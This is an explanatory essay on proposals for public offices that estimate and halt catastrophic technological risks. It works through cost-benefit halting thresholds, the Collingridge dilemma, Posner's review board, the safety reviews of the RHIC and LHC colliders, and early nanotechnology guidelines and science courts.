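# Public bodies that forecast and halt dangerous technologies

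## What it means to track and halt a technology

Over roughly the past two decades, scholars, legislators and campaigners have proposed that governments set up a public office to estimate the catastrophic risks of emerging technologies, and that its estimates be grounds for slowing or stopping a technology before anyone deploys it. The proposals cover fields as different as particle physics, nanotechnology, the engineering of viruses and artificial intelligence (AI). A catastrophic risk here means a risk of harm to a large part of a nation or of humanity. An existential risk is narrower. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter in the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser, defines it as a risk of humanity's premature extinction or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

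A country could, for example, have a national risk officer with a small staff of scientists and statisticians. Every January the officer would publish a table of new technologies, giving the probability that each will cause a catastrophe within ten years and a range for the number of deaths. If any probability passed 1 in 10,000, the law would require a licensing authority to suspend work on that technology within thirty days. The suspension would last until the developer showed that the danger had fallen.

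This arrangement combines three functions. The officer tracks technologies by watching their progress and estimating the harm they could do. The threshold of 1 in 10,000 is a trigger, a finding that requires or permits an authority to act. The licensing authority has halting power, which means it can legally forbid, suspend or withdraw a project or product.

Forecasting and halting can easily be separated. A weather service forecasts a hurricane's path, but a governor or a mayor orders the evacuation. Many governments keep a national risk register, which lists possible disasters and their rough likelihoods, but no official has to act when an entry gets worse. A court can close a laboratory without estimating the danger itself. A government can also stop an activity first and estimate the danger afterwards, as the United States did when it suspended funding for certain experiments on viruses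 while experts assessed the danger. Without a trigger linking forecasts to action, an office with good estimates and an authority with ample powers can coexist for years without either having to take notice of the other.

### When a halt is worth its cost

Suppose the estimate exists. Cost-benefit analysis, which compares the expected gains and losses of a decision in a common unit, gives a simple rule. Halt if

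p × s × L > C

where p is the probability of catastrophe if the work goes on, s is the share of the expected harm that a halt would prevent, L is the size of the loss, and C is the cost of the halt, including the benefits that society forgoes.

In an invented case, experts put the chance that a new technique will kill ten million people at 1 in 1,000. If the government values each life at $10 million, the loss would be $100 trillion. Half of the danger comes from work abroad, which the government can't stop, so a national halt would prevent only half of the expected harm. The left side is then 0.001 × 0.5 × $100 trillion, or $50 billion. If the halt would cost $20 billion in forgone products and treatments, the government should halt the work. If it would cost $200 billion, the government should let the work continue and look for a cheaper safeguard.

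Dividing the cost of a halt by the loss it could prevent gives the break-even probability, which is 1 in 2,500 for the $20 billion halt and 1 in 250 for the $200 billion one. An authority that cannot tell whether the true probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 can still choose the $20 billion halt, because both are higher than 1 in 2,500. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends this kind of breakeven analysis to regulators who know the range of possible outcomes but not their probabilities. The American judge Richard Posner has done the reverse calculation, using what a government spends on prevention to infer the probability that would justify the spending.

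The estimated value of preventing a technological catastrophe depends heavily on the inputs. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, started from a world output of $70 trillion a year. Assuming no growth and a discount rate of 3 per cent, it valued all future output at more than $2,000 trillion. Participants at a 2008 conference on global risks had put the chance of a technological catastrophe within a century above 10 per cent, or about 0.1 per cent a year. Assuming that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the total value, the brief concluded that insurance against it was worth at least $200 billion a year.

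That sum leaves out s, so it is the value of removing the whole risk. A measure that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth $2 billion. The estimate of p came from people who had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, and how accurately anyone can forecast such events is in dispute. L is at least as uncertain. The same brief quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that extinction would prevent some 500 trillion future lives. If L is that large, almost any probability above zero would justify almost any halt, so the choice of whose lives to count can settle the question before scientists estimate the probability.

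### False alarms

Dangerous technologies are presumably rare, so even a good watchdog will be wrong about most of the technologies it flags. Suppose a watchdog reviews 1,000 new technologies, one of which would cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that it never misses a dangerous technology and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the safe ones. It will flag the dangerous one and about 50 of the 999 others, so a flagged technology has only about a 2 per cent chance of being the dangerous one.

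Whether 50 needless halts are too many depends on the stakes. At $20 billion each, 51 halts cost about $1 trillion. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a halt prevents half of that loss, the policy saves nearly fifty times what it costs. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the policy would cost twice what it saves. The policy is harder to defend politically than economically, because fifty developers have a real grievance, some of them will see a competitor abroad finish the same work safely, and a prevented catastrophe leaves no evidence that the watchdog was right.

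A flag can lead first to an inexpensive second review instead of a halt. If that review also has a 5 per cent error rate, two or three of the 50 false alarms will survive it, and a technology that fails both reviews will have about a 29 per cent chance of being the dangerous one. This assumes that the two reviews make their mistakes independently, which probably won't be the case if both panels read the same papers and consult the same experts.

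### Precaution and the presumption for innovation

All of these calculations need a probability, but the precautionary principle holds that serious possible harm can justify action before anyone has proved it likely. In its broadest form, the principle would forbid a great deal, since almost anything new might do serious harm. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, limited it to catastrophic worst cases. He argued that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and that politicians may delay without good reason when the burdens of precaution are immediate and the benefits are in the distant future. He has also argued that when a harm would be irreversible, it is worth giving something up to keep the choice open.

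His remaining ground is the difference between risk and uncertainty. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. One response is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein discusses, illustrates it with two options. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would take B. Gardiner, following John Rawls, holds that maximin is reasonable when there are no reliable probabilities, when the worst outcome is unacceptable, and when the chooser cares little about the gains given up. He adds that the threat must be realistic.

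Sunstein's main objection to maximin is that governments usually care about the gains they would give up, and eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate very large benefits to health, safety and income. He imagines a technology that could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. Maximin would require a ban, which seems absurd when the possible loss is so small. He also says that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which earlier writers used as model cases for maximin, now look badly out of date as examples. He still thinks it sensible to follow the rule when the worst case is far worse than the alternatives and precaution gives up little, and a regulator can often judge both conditions without probabilities.

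Opponents of strong precaution start from the opposite presumption, that innovation should go ahead unless somebody shows that it does harm. Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, traces public support for research and the freedom of scientific inquiry to this presumption, and observes that the main, intended effects of innovations are usually beneficial. Beckstead and Ord note that over 150 years average British incomes rose more than sevenfold and life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80, figures that already reflect the harm from every accident. They make an exception for unprecedented risks to large parts of the world or to human survival. A good record cannot settle whether a technology might cause extinction, because nobody would survive an extinction to record it.

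In law, the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. A precautionary statute requires the developer to show that a technology is safe, often through prior approval, which means that nothing may be released or run until an authority permits it. Under a statute that favours innovation, the authority must instead show that the technology is dangerous. Whoever bears the burden tends to lose when there is little evidence, so the choice of who bears it may matter more than any number the risk officer publishes.

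### The Collingridge dilemma

A technology is easiest to halt or change when it is young, but people then know too little about its harms to justify doing so. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car (recounted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Manufacturers and governments could have altered its design with little trouble in 1908, when nobody could foresee smog or leaded petrol. The damage is now obvious, but cities, jobs and habits depend on the car.

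Under the halting rule, waiting makes p clearer, but s shrinks and C grows in the meantime. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes the related argument that, in systems where failures cascade, intervening on limited information might still prevent the harm, but waiting for fuller information might make the intervention too late to work.

Collingridge still thought some control was possible. He advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep alternatives available, for example by building many small units instead of a few very large ones. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of the mistakes to come, which Collingridge had declared impossible in a technology's early days. The difficulty is worse for catastrophic risks,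 which the Future of Humanity Institute's brief warns people cannot learn to handle by trial and error. Because a society must survive a mistake to correct it, somebody has to attempt an early forecast of these risks, even if the forecast is poor.

The dilemma is also more severe for some technologies than for others. Parson explains the difference by separating what a society knows about a risk from its capacity to control it. A new engine may burn fuel in a new way, but chemists already understand its exhaust. Engineers cannot calculate every path to a nuclear reactor accident, but the plants are few, competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. Knowledge was weaker still in early research on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) and in particle physics, but each field was a small community that depended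 on public money, which funders could withhold. Parson puts AI and nanotechnology among the hardest cases. Each term covers many different activities, and a legal boundary around them is likely to catch harmless work, miss dangerous work, or invite small changes that evade it. He admits that luck may have contributed to the successes.

### Why governments neglect these risks

Even a government that could make a reasonable estimate might not act on it. The Oxford brief gives four reasons. Every country benefits from protection against a global catastrophe, whoever pays for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. The events have no precedent, and risks tend to attract attention only after something has happened. The costs of regulation fall on a few companies, which lobby against it, while the benefits are spread across a public that hardly notices them. Future generations, who have the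 most to gain, cannot vote.

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people in companies and civil society. The interviews ran from late 2019 through 2020. The interviewees had little faith in existing arrangements, and several thought that governments would act only after a disaster. In late 2019, months before Covid-19 spread, one senior adviser recalled that Americans rethought homeland security only after the September 11 attacks, and feared that the world would treat pandemic preparedness the same way.

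Their explanations were often mundane. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat each emergency as an unpredictable exception. A health security specialist described asking a finance ministry to fund "preparedness," a term with no standard definition, and facing pointed questions about the return on investment. A former government researcher blamed limited "bandwidth" as much as bad incentives, and compared legislators to single parents with three jobs. Another interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and suggested speaking of "tail end risk mitigation" instead.

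The researchers found their sixteen interviewees through trusted contacts and further introductions, so the interviews can show the range of opinion among policymakers but not how common each opinion is. They also help to separate risks that policymakers overlook from risks they neglect because of competing interests. An office that keeps unlikely disasters in front of busy ministers could plausibly reduce the first kind of neglect. It would have much less effect on military rivalry, on short election cycles, or on one interviewee's worry that businesses facing strict rules in one country might move to another, which is the s of the halting rule. Nathan and Hyams conclude that anyone proposing a new institution must explain how it would deal with the interests that could undermine it. Their interviewees did not bring up such institutions unprompted, and some distrusted grand designs. "No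 matter what lovely system you want to create, it doesn't work," the health security specialist said, citing turf battles and mission creep.

Whether that is too gloomy depends on how a particular body works, and five questions bring out the differences:

- Who makes the estimate? A developer usually knows the technology best and has the most to lose from a high figure. An outside panel has less at stake and often less information.
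- By what method do they make it? Engineers can combine the known failure rates of a reactor's parts. For a technology with no operating history, they may have only theory and expert judgement.
- What triggers action? It may be a number, a finding of danger or an official's discretion, and the law may require a response or merely permit one.
- Who can stop the work? A funding agency can cut off a university laboratory but not a company with its own money, and a national regulator has no power over a laboratory abroad.
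- Who bears the burden of proof? If the evidence is inconclusive, the answer determines whether the work stops or goes on.

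## Posner's review board and the safety of particle colliders

Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) concentrates on asteroid impacts, climate change, bioterrorism and accidents in particle accelerators, which collide subatomic particles at close to the speed of light. Posner, then a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, wanted Congress to consider creating a "federal catastrophic-risks assessment board" to guard against scientific accidents. The board would review every research project in specified fields, such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics. The law would forbid any project that the board found "would create an undue risk to human survival" (quoted in Kapusta 2008, *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*).

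Under this wording, review is compulsory and the board, not the laboratory, makes the estimate. A project goes ahead unless the board finds an undue risk, so the burden of proof is in effect on the board. The sentence does not define "undue" or specify who would sit on the board. Membership matters because Posner complained that the scientists who had declared colliders safe wanted the experiments to happen.

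Posner also proposed a heavy tax on greenhouse gas emissions and an international environmental agency. He wanted law schools to train more lawyers who are comfortable with science, and he discussed a science court for technical disputes. In *Anti-Prognostication*, Stone (2005) notes that Posner offered his policies as hypotheticals for discussion, not for immediate action. Stone also doubts that regulators would follow Posner's economics, and cites two economists who found that American water officials had completely ignored such advice.

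### Inferring a probability from a budget

Posner judged risks by cost-benefit analysis. When nobody knew the probability of a catastrophe, he used his reverse calculation:

implied probability per year = E / L

where E is what the government already spends each year on prevention and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. If the best guess at the true probability is much higher than the implied one, the government should spend more.

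Posner supposed that the worst bioterrorist attack would kill 100 million Americans. At $7 million a life, that is a loss of $700 trillion, which he raised to $1 quadrillion to cover other harm. The United States was spending about $2 billion a year against the threat. Dividing $2 billion by $1 quadrillion gives an implied probability of two in a million a year. In *The Big One*, a long review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) guesses that the true probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year, at least fifty times higher. Posner gave no figure but also thought the probability was much higher than the implied one.

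The method is more reliable for asteroids, because astronomers can estimate how often they strike. Posner put spending on that threat at about $4 million a year. He valued the loss from a two-kilometre asteroid, which might kill 1.5 billion people, at $3 quadrillion. Dividing the spending by the loss gives an implied probability of about 1 in 750 million a year, but the scientific estimate was about 1 in 250,000.

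Parson objects that the ratio compares total spending (E) with total loss (L), when a government needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. If no available measure makes a catastrophe less likely, the right budget is zero, however bad the catastrophe would be. If a cheap measure would eliminate the danger, the right budget is small. If the probability falls with spending as P = k / E^a, where k is a constant and a measures how strongly spending reduces the probability, the best budget satisfies E / L = a × P. Posner's ratio then gives the true probability only if a equals 1. If a is 0.1, doubling the budget cuts the probability by about 7 per cent, and a government that spends exactly the right amount will seem to underrate the danger tenfold. Parson tolerates the shortcut because Posner used it only to compare numbers that are far apart. A fiftyfold gap, as in the bioterrorism case,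 would still be fivefold after a tenfold correction.

Parson is more critical of how unevenly Posner applied his own method. Posner valued a life at $2 million or more in some calculations, but at only $50,000 when the probability of death was below one in a million, and Parson finds none of the reasons for this persuasive. The catastrophes ranged from the loss of a fifth of economic output to the destruction of the Earth. For climate change, Posner left out about $3 billion of yearly American spending on technology. After correcting this and moving the loss a few decades into the future, Parson got an implied probability of about 1 in 10,000 a year, close enough to expert opinion that existing spending might have been about right. When Posner turned to remedies, such as wider police powers against terrorism, he dropped the ratio and argued from the details of each danger.

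Baruch Fischhoff, who studies the psychology of judgement, raised a more basic problem in *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005). He asked how anyone can know that society is doing too little about some of these risks and too much about others if nobody knows how big they are. Posner's partial answer is that a budget that implies a probability of two in a million is probably too low if every informed guess is at least fifty times higher, even if the guesses differ widely. That doesn't help when the true probability might be one in a million or zero, as with particle colliders.

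### The strangelet scenario

In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, began experiments with its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collided gold nuclei to recreate the state of matter just after the Big Bang. Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. Some physicists had speculated that matter that also contained strange quarks might be more stable than ordinary matter. A small lump of such matter is called a strangelet.

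A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a nearby nucleus, which has a positive charge. The larger lump would briefly be positive, then capture electrons, become negative again and attract the next nucleus. If nothing interrupted the cycle, the Earth would become a very dense sphere about 100 metres across. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would gather a cloud of electrons and behave like an ordinary atom.

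The fear reached the public in 1999 through letters to *Scientific American* and an article in *The Sunday Times*. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, appointed four physicists to investigate. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded that a disaster was possible only if strange matter was stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) lasted long enough to do damage, their stable form was negatively charged, and the collisions produced one. They thought each condition unlikely, especially the last, since strangelets are cold and fragile and the collisions are extremely hot. Even a model that deliberately overestimated production gave about one dangerous strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions, while RHIC's planned ten-year run would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions.

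Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory had dealt with a similar worry more quietly. In January 1978 a committee of seven spent a day and a half considering whether its accelerator could create superdense matter that would grow without limit. The members included an associate director of the laboratory and one of the physicists who had first suggested that such matter might exist. They agreed unanimously that the accelerator would not create it, and a one-page paper recorded their view. When Kapusta later asked the director's office for a copy, the office had no record of one.

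Posner objected that the four Brookhaven reviewers had strong motives for wanting the experiments to go ahead. Kapusta, himself a physicist, replied that the two experimentalists had never, to his knowledge, worked in the same collaboration, that the two theorists had not published together before the review, and that physicists enjoy finding mistakes in one another's work. But reviewers can be independent of each other and still share an interest in seeing the collider run. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, quotes the physicist Francesco Calogero, who thought that most of the experts cared more about public relations than about complete objectivity. Calogero suggested that Brookhaven appoint a blue team to assess the danger objectively and a red team to try in earnest to prove that the experiments were dangerous.

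### Bounds from the Moon and the stars

The reviewers also looked for evidence that did not rest on theory alone. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding with matter for billions of years. If N similar collisions have happened without a disaster, the probability of disaster is unlikely to be much above 1/N for one collision, or n/N for n new ones. Physicists had used this reasoning against the fear that a collision might make empty space collapse into a different state and destroy everything. With about 10⁴⁷ past collisions and 2 × 10¹¹ planned ones, the bound is 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

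To assess the risk from strangelets, the Brookhaven team looked at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. They calculated that very heavy nuclei had struck lunar iron at RHIC's energies about 2 × 10¹⁷ times. The Moon has survived these collisions, which number a million times RHIC's planned total.

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, pointed out a gap in this argument. A cosmic ray strikes a stationary target, so a strangelet made on the Moon might fly off at nearly the speed of light and break up when it hit another nucleus. RHIC's two beams met head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. They therefore considered head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would collect in the gas that forms stars and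 later destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often collisions can produce dangerous strangelets.

This argument has a gap too. Jaffe and colleagues noted that a strangelet might decay before it reached a star but still last long enough to cause harm on Earth. They did not think such a particle plausible, and said that their case rested on basic physics, not on evidence from the Moon or the stars.

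*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) collects both teams' upper bounds on the probability of catastrophe during a ten-year run. Multiplying each bound by the world population of about 6 billion gives an upper bound on expected deaths.

| Team and assumption | Upper bound on the probability | Upper bound on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, most favourable | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
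| Brookhaven, intermediate | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven, least favourable | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| CERN, rapid destruction | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| CERN, slow destruction | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

### How small is small enough?

These figures are upper bounds, and Kent stresses that they are consistent with a true risk of zero. He objected that both teams found them reassuring. Dar and colleagues had written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but over that period their bound would allow a high probability of destroying the Earth. The Brookhaven team's first draft said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error. After Kent's criticism, the team removed such statements and tightened its bounds tenfold. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly based on the first draft, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven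 to seek authorisation again.

He then asked whether the government would have allowed RHIC to run if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. He thought the government clearly would not have, so the CERN team's main bound could not be reassuring by itself. The team's leader called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But insurers and safety regulators routinely make such calculations, and under the usual assumption of risk aversion, a small chance of killing everyone is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths.

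Kent also compared the bounds with British rules on nuclear waste, which he read as ruling out anything above a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. To be consistent, a government would have to keep the risk of killing everyone below about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, even if it gave no weight to future generations. An asteroid large enough to threaten human survival has about a 1 in 100 million chance of striking each year, which is ten million times that limit. Kent conceded that counting the benefits of research might justify a looser one. He advised agreeing on an acceptable limit before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and having experts with no stake in the work join the debate.

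Posner's calculation for RHIC shows how a board without an agreed limit might reason. He put the benefits at $250 million a year, which left $400 million after the collider's costs. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion and estimated its probability at 1 in 10 million a year. Over ten years, the danger therefore cost about $500 million, which gave the collider a net loss of $100 million. Using the CERN team's main bound instead, Parson puts the cost of the danger at $10 million, far below the $400 million surplus. But if a life is worth $2 million instead of Posner's $50,000, that $10 million becomes $400 million and the surplus disappears. A board could therefore justify either decision with defensible numbers. Parson thinks the real choice is between prudence and the pursuit of knowledge, and that people would mostly use the calculation to defend a decision they had already made.

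The government could have stopped RHIC without Posner's board, because the Department of Energy owned it. Mises Daily's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a libertarian review, argues that ending federal funding would have removed the danger without any new officials, since private investors had little reason to build such a machine. The board would have added a duty to examine the risk and a legal consequence for an unfavorable finding.

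### The Large Hadron Collider in court

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008, collides protons at much higher energies. The main fear was now that it might create a small black hole that would consume the Earth. Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, but nobody had observed this happening. A safety study by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore made three arguments in sequence. First, several theories imply that the black holes would decay. Second, if they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the Earth has left, or similar ones would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars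 that astronomers can still see.

Two opponents of the LHC, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, sued in a federal court in Hawaii. Wagner had written to *Scientific American* about RHIC in 1999. Arvidsson's thesis (2023) lists their two main grounds as the precautionary principle and the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. The judge dismissed the suit in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, because the United States had paid only a small part of the cost and did not control the collider. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. Neither court decided whether the LHC was safe. Posner's board would have had the same jurisdictional problem, since an American law cannot forbid an experiment near Geneva.

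Johnson argues in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) that courts could also avoid ruling on the safety of RHIC, an entirely American collider, by using administrative law and doctrines of judicial restraint. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he adds that assessing an experiment may require the knowledge the experiment is meant to produce. He also observes that when scientists calculate a tiny probability of disaster, the chance they have made a mistake is many times larger.

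### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned that observation into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. A safety report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose that it is one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The second term is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times what the report gives.

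A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. The CERN team's argument about RHIC had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error. Specialists make mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

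In 2005, five years after RHIC started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the collider's safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because only the inhabitants of surviving planets can consider the question. They corrected for this by using evidence about when planets form, and obtained an upper bound on the risk of less than 1 in a trillion a year.

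If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people alive, P(X) must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Under the formula, if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues saw no good basis for assuming it was that low. They concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final and called for a further assessment by experts from several fields.

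This conclusion depends on P(X | not A), which nobody knows how to estimate. A flaw in the safety argument does not itself make the collider dangerous. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, it would have to produce a black hole that failed to evaporate, lost its charge and grew quickly. If each of those four events had a 1 in 100 chance even when the argument was flawed, and if they were independent, P(X | not A) would be 1 in 100 million and the expected deaths would be less than a hundredth of one. They may not be independent, though, because a single mistake about gravity could affect several of them. The formula is therefore a better reason to check the argument again than to cancel the experiment. Giddings and Mangano's design suits the formula well, because each of their later arguments is meant to hold if the earlier ones fail.

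Ord and colleagues also respond to the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. Nobody can describe how dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two dangers cancel out. Colliders differ because physicists had described specific ways they might destroy the world, even if they thought these very unlikely.

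### What a safe run proves

RHIC ran for more than two decades, and the LHC helped physicists discover the Higgs boson in 2012. Neither harmed the Earth. On one view, halting them would have been a mistake. Kapusta knew of no professional physicist who truly feared that such an experiment could end the world, and even Kent accepts that the strangelet risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. In that case, a halt would have prevented no harm and deprived society of the discoveries.

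The safe outcome adds very little to this argument. If the true risk from RHIC had been 1 in 100,000 over ten years, the Earth would still have had a 99.999 per cent chance of surviving. People who believed in that risk and people who believed in none both expected the Earth to survive, so its survival gives neither group much reason to change its mind. The first atomic bomb test, in 1945, was similar. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) recounts that some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and that they called for more work on the question in their report. People can now be confident there was no danger mainly because physicists understand the process better, not because the first test went well.

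The decision to start RHIC therefore has to be judged on what Brookhaven knew at the time and how well it checked. Kent thought that more theoretical research, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have reduced the risk bounds greatly before the full programme began. A red team might have found the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom noticed five years later. Both steps would have cost far less than abandoning the collider, but Posner's proposal, as worded, let the board only forbid a project, not delay it until this work was done.

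## Nanotechnology: proposed controls and the response of chemical regulators

Posner wanted his board to review nanotechnology, although he thought its worst dangers were decades away. The term "nanotechnology" covers both a large existing industry and a kind of machine that nobody has built.

The industry sells nanomaterials, which are particles, tubes and coatings less than about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. At that size, a familiar substance can become stronger, more reactive or more conductive. Manufacturers put nanomaterials in sunscreens, batteries and plastics. The dangers resemble those of other chemicals. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) explains that people may inhale the particles or absorb them through the skin, and that some particles may pass from the blood into the brain.

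The American engineer Eric Drexler described the assembler, a machine that nobody has built, in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Assemblers would position molecules one at a time and bond them into products of any size, a process now called molecular manufacturing. An assembler that carried its own instructions and could find its own raw materials might also copy itself without human help. Drexler imagined a replicator that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Starting from one replicator, 36 doublings in ten hours would produce about 69 billion. If the raw materials lasted, the replicators would weigh a tonne within a day. Enthusiasts used the name "grey goo" for the worst case, in which escaped replicators consume all living things.

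Scientists disagree about whether such a machine is possible. The physicist Richard Jones, in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, accepts that machines can work at the scale of single molecules, because living cells are full of them. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that no mechanical "fingers" could place atoms as Drexler's plan required. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded and which took his side, says Smalley conceded in 2003 that an assembler could use tools resembling enzymes. Smalley still held that such chemistry needs water, which would rule out the hard, diamond-like structures in Drexler's designs.

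### A court for scientific facts

In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a way to handle disputes of this kind. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces the idea to Kantrowitz's distrust of scientific advisory committees, whose members had often made up their minds beforehand and did not answer to the public. He wanted an institution, which journalists called the science court, that would separate scientific questions from political ones, keep judges apart from advocates and publish its conclusions.

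In 1976 a White House task force under Kantrowitz designed a court for scientific disputes. Scientists on each side would argue their case and cross-examine their opponents. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields. They would publish the statements that both sides accepted, their findings on the contested ones, and a list of questions that the evidence could not settle. Officials and legislators would still decide what to do, so the court could not have halted a technology itself.

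About 250 people attended a conference on the plan that September, and by January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial. Jimmy Carter then replaced Gerald Ford as president, his administration had other priorities, and the full trial never took place. Critics had objected that nobody can separate facts from values so neatly, since choosing which facts to examine is itself a political decision. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who has argued for reviving science courts in a different form, makes a similar objection in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022).

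The sociologist Allan Mazur, a member of the task force, thought small trials had answered this objection. In one, he refereed a dispute about whether high-voltage power lines harm health. The two sides had opposed each other for three years without direct contact. The scientists who feared harm wrote down their factual claims, the other side called the claims vague and untestable, and a revised list resolved most of the complaints. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, reports that opponents in such trials usually disagreed about far fewer facts than they had supposed. Nobody had the data to settle the facts still in dispute, so he concluded that the court could do without judges.

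He also found that the side losing the political argument always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be pushed into one. This seriously weakens a voluntary procedure for dangerous technologies, because a developer whose work is already going ahead has little reason to take part.

Drexler adapted the idea of a science court for nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation*. In his "fact forums", each side would list the facts it considered most important, a referee would help them find wording they could both accept, and a technical panel would give an opinion on the points still in dispute. The forums would not address policy. A forum could have clarified what Drexler and Smalley disagreed about, but neither it nor a science court could have made anyone act on the findings.

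### Foresight's guidelines and Joy's relinquishment

In February 1999 Drexler and eleven others met in Monterey, California, to draft safety rules for molecular manufacturing. The version that the Foresight Institute published in 2000 says that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". It suggests making replicators depend on a "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, so that they would stop working outside the factory, or sending them instructions by radio so that they carry none of their own. Any instructions they did carry could be encrypted so that a copying error would scramble the whole blueprint, which would prevent the machines from evolving through accumulated mutations.

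By 2006 the guidelines had become a set of scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments rated their own compliance from 0 to 5. Nobody could stop a developer with a low score, although the drafters expected that later versions might lead to random inspections, insurance requirements or legal penalties. They had modelled the guidelines on the American ones for recombinant DNA, which private companies had followed voluntarily. Jacobstein, who revised the nanotechnology guidelines, admits that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation made it harder to get them accepted.

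The drafters declined to endorse any treaty, arguing that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it. This argument is strong for sabotage, since one determined group might be enough, but weak for accidents. If 10,000 laboratories each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing a replicator, the chance of at least one release would be about 63 per cent. A ban that closed all but one of them would reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000, unless the remaining laboratory was much more careless than the others.

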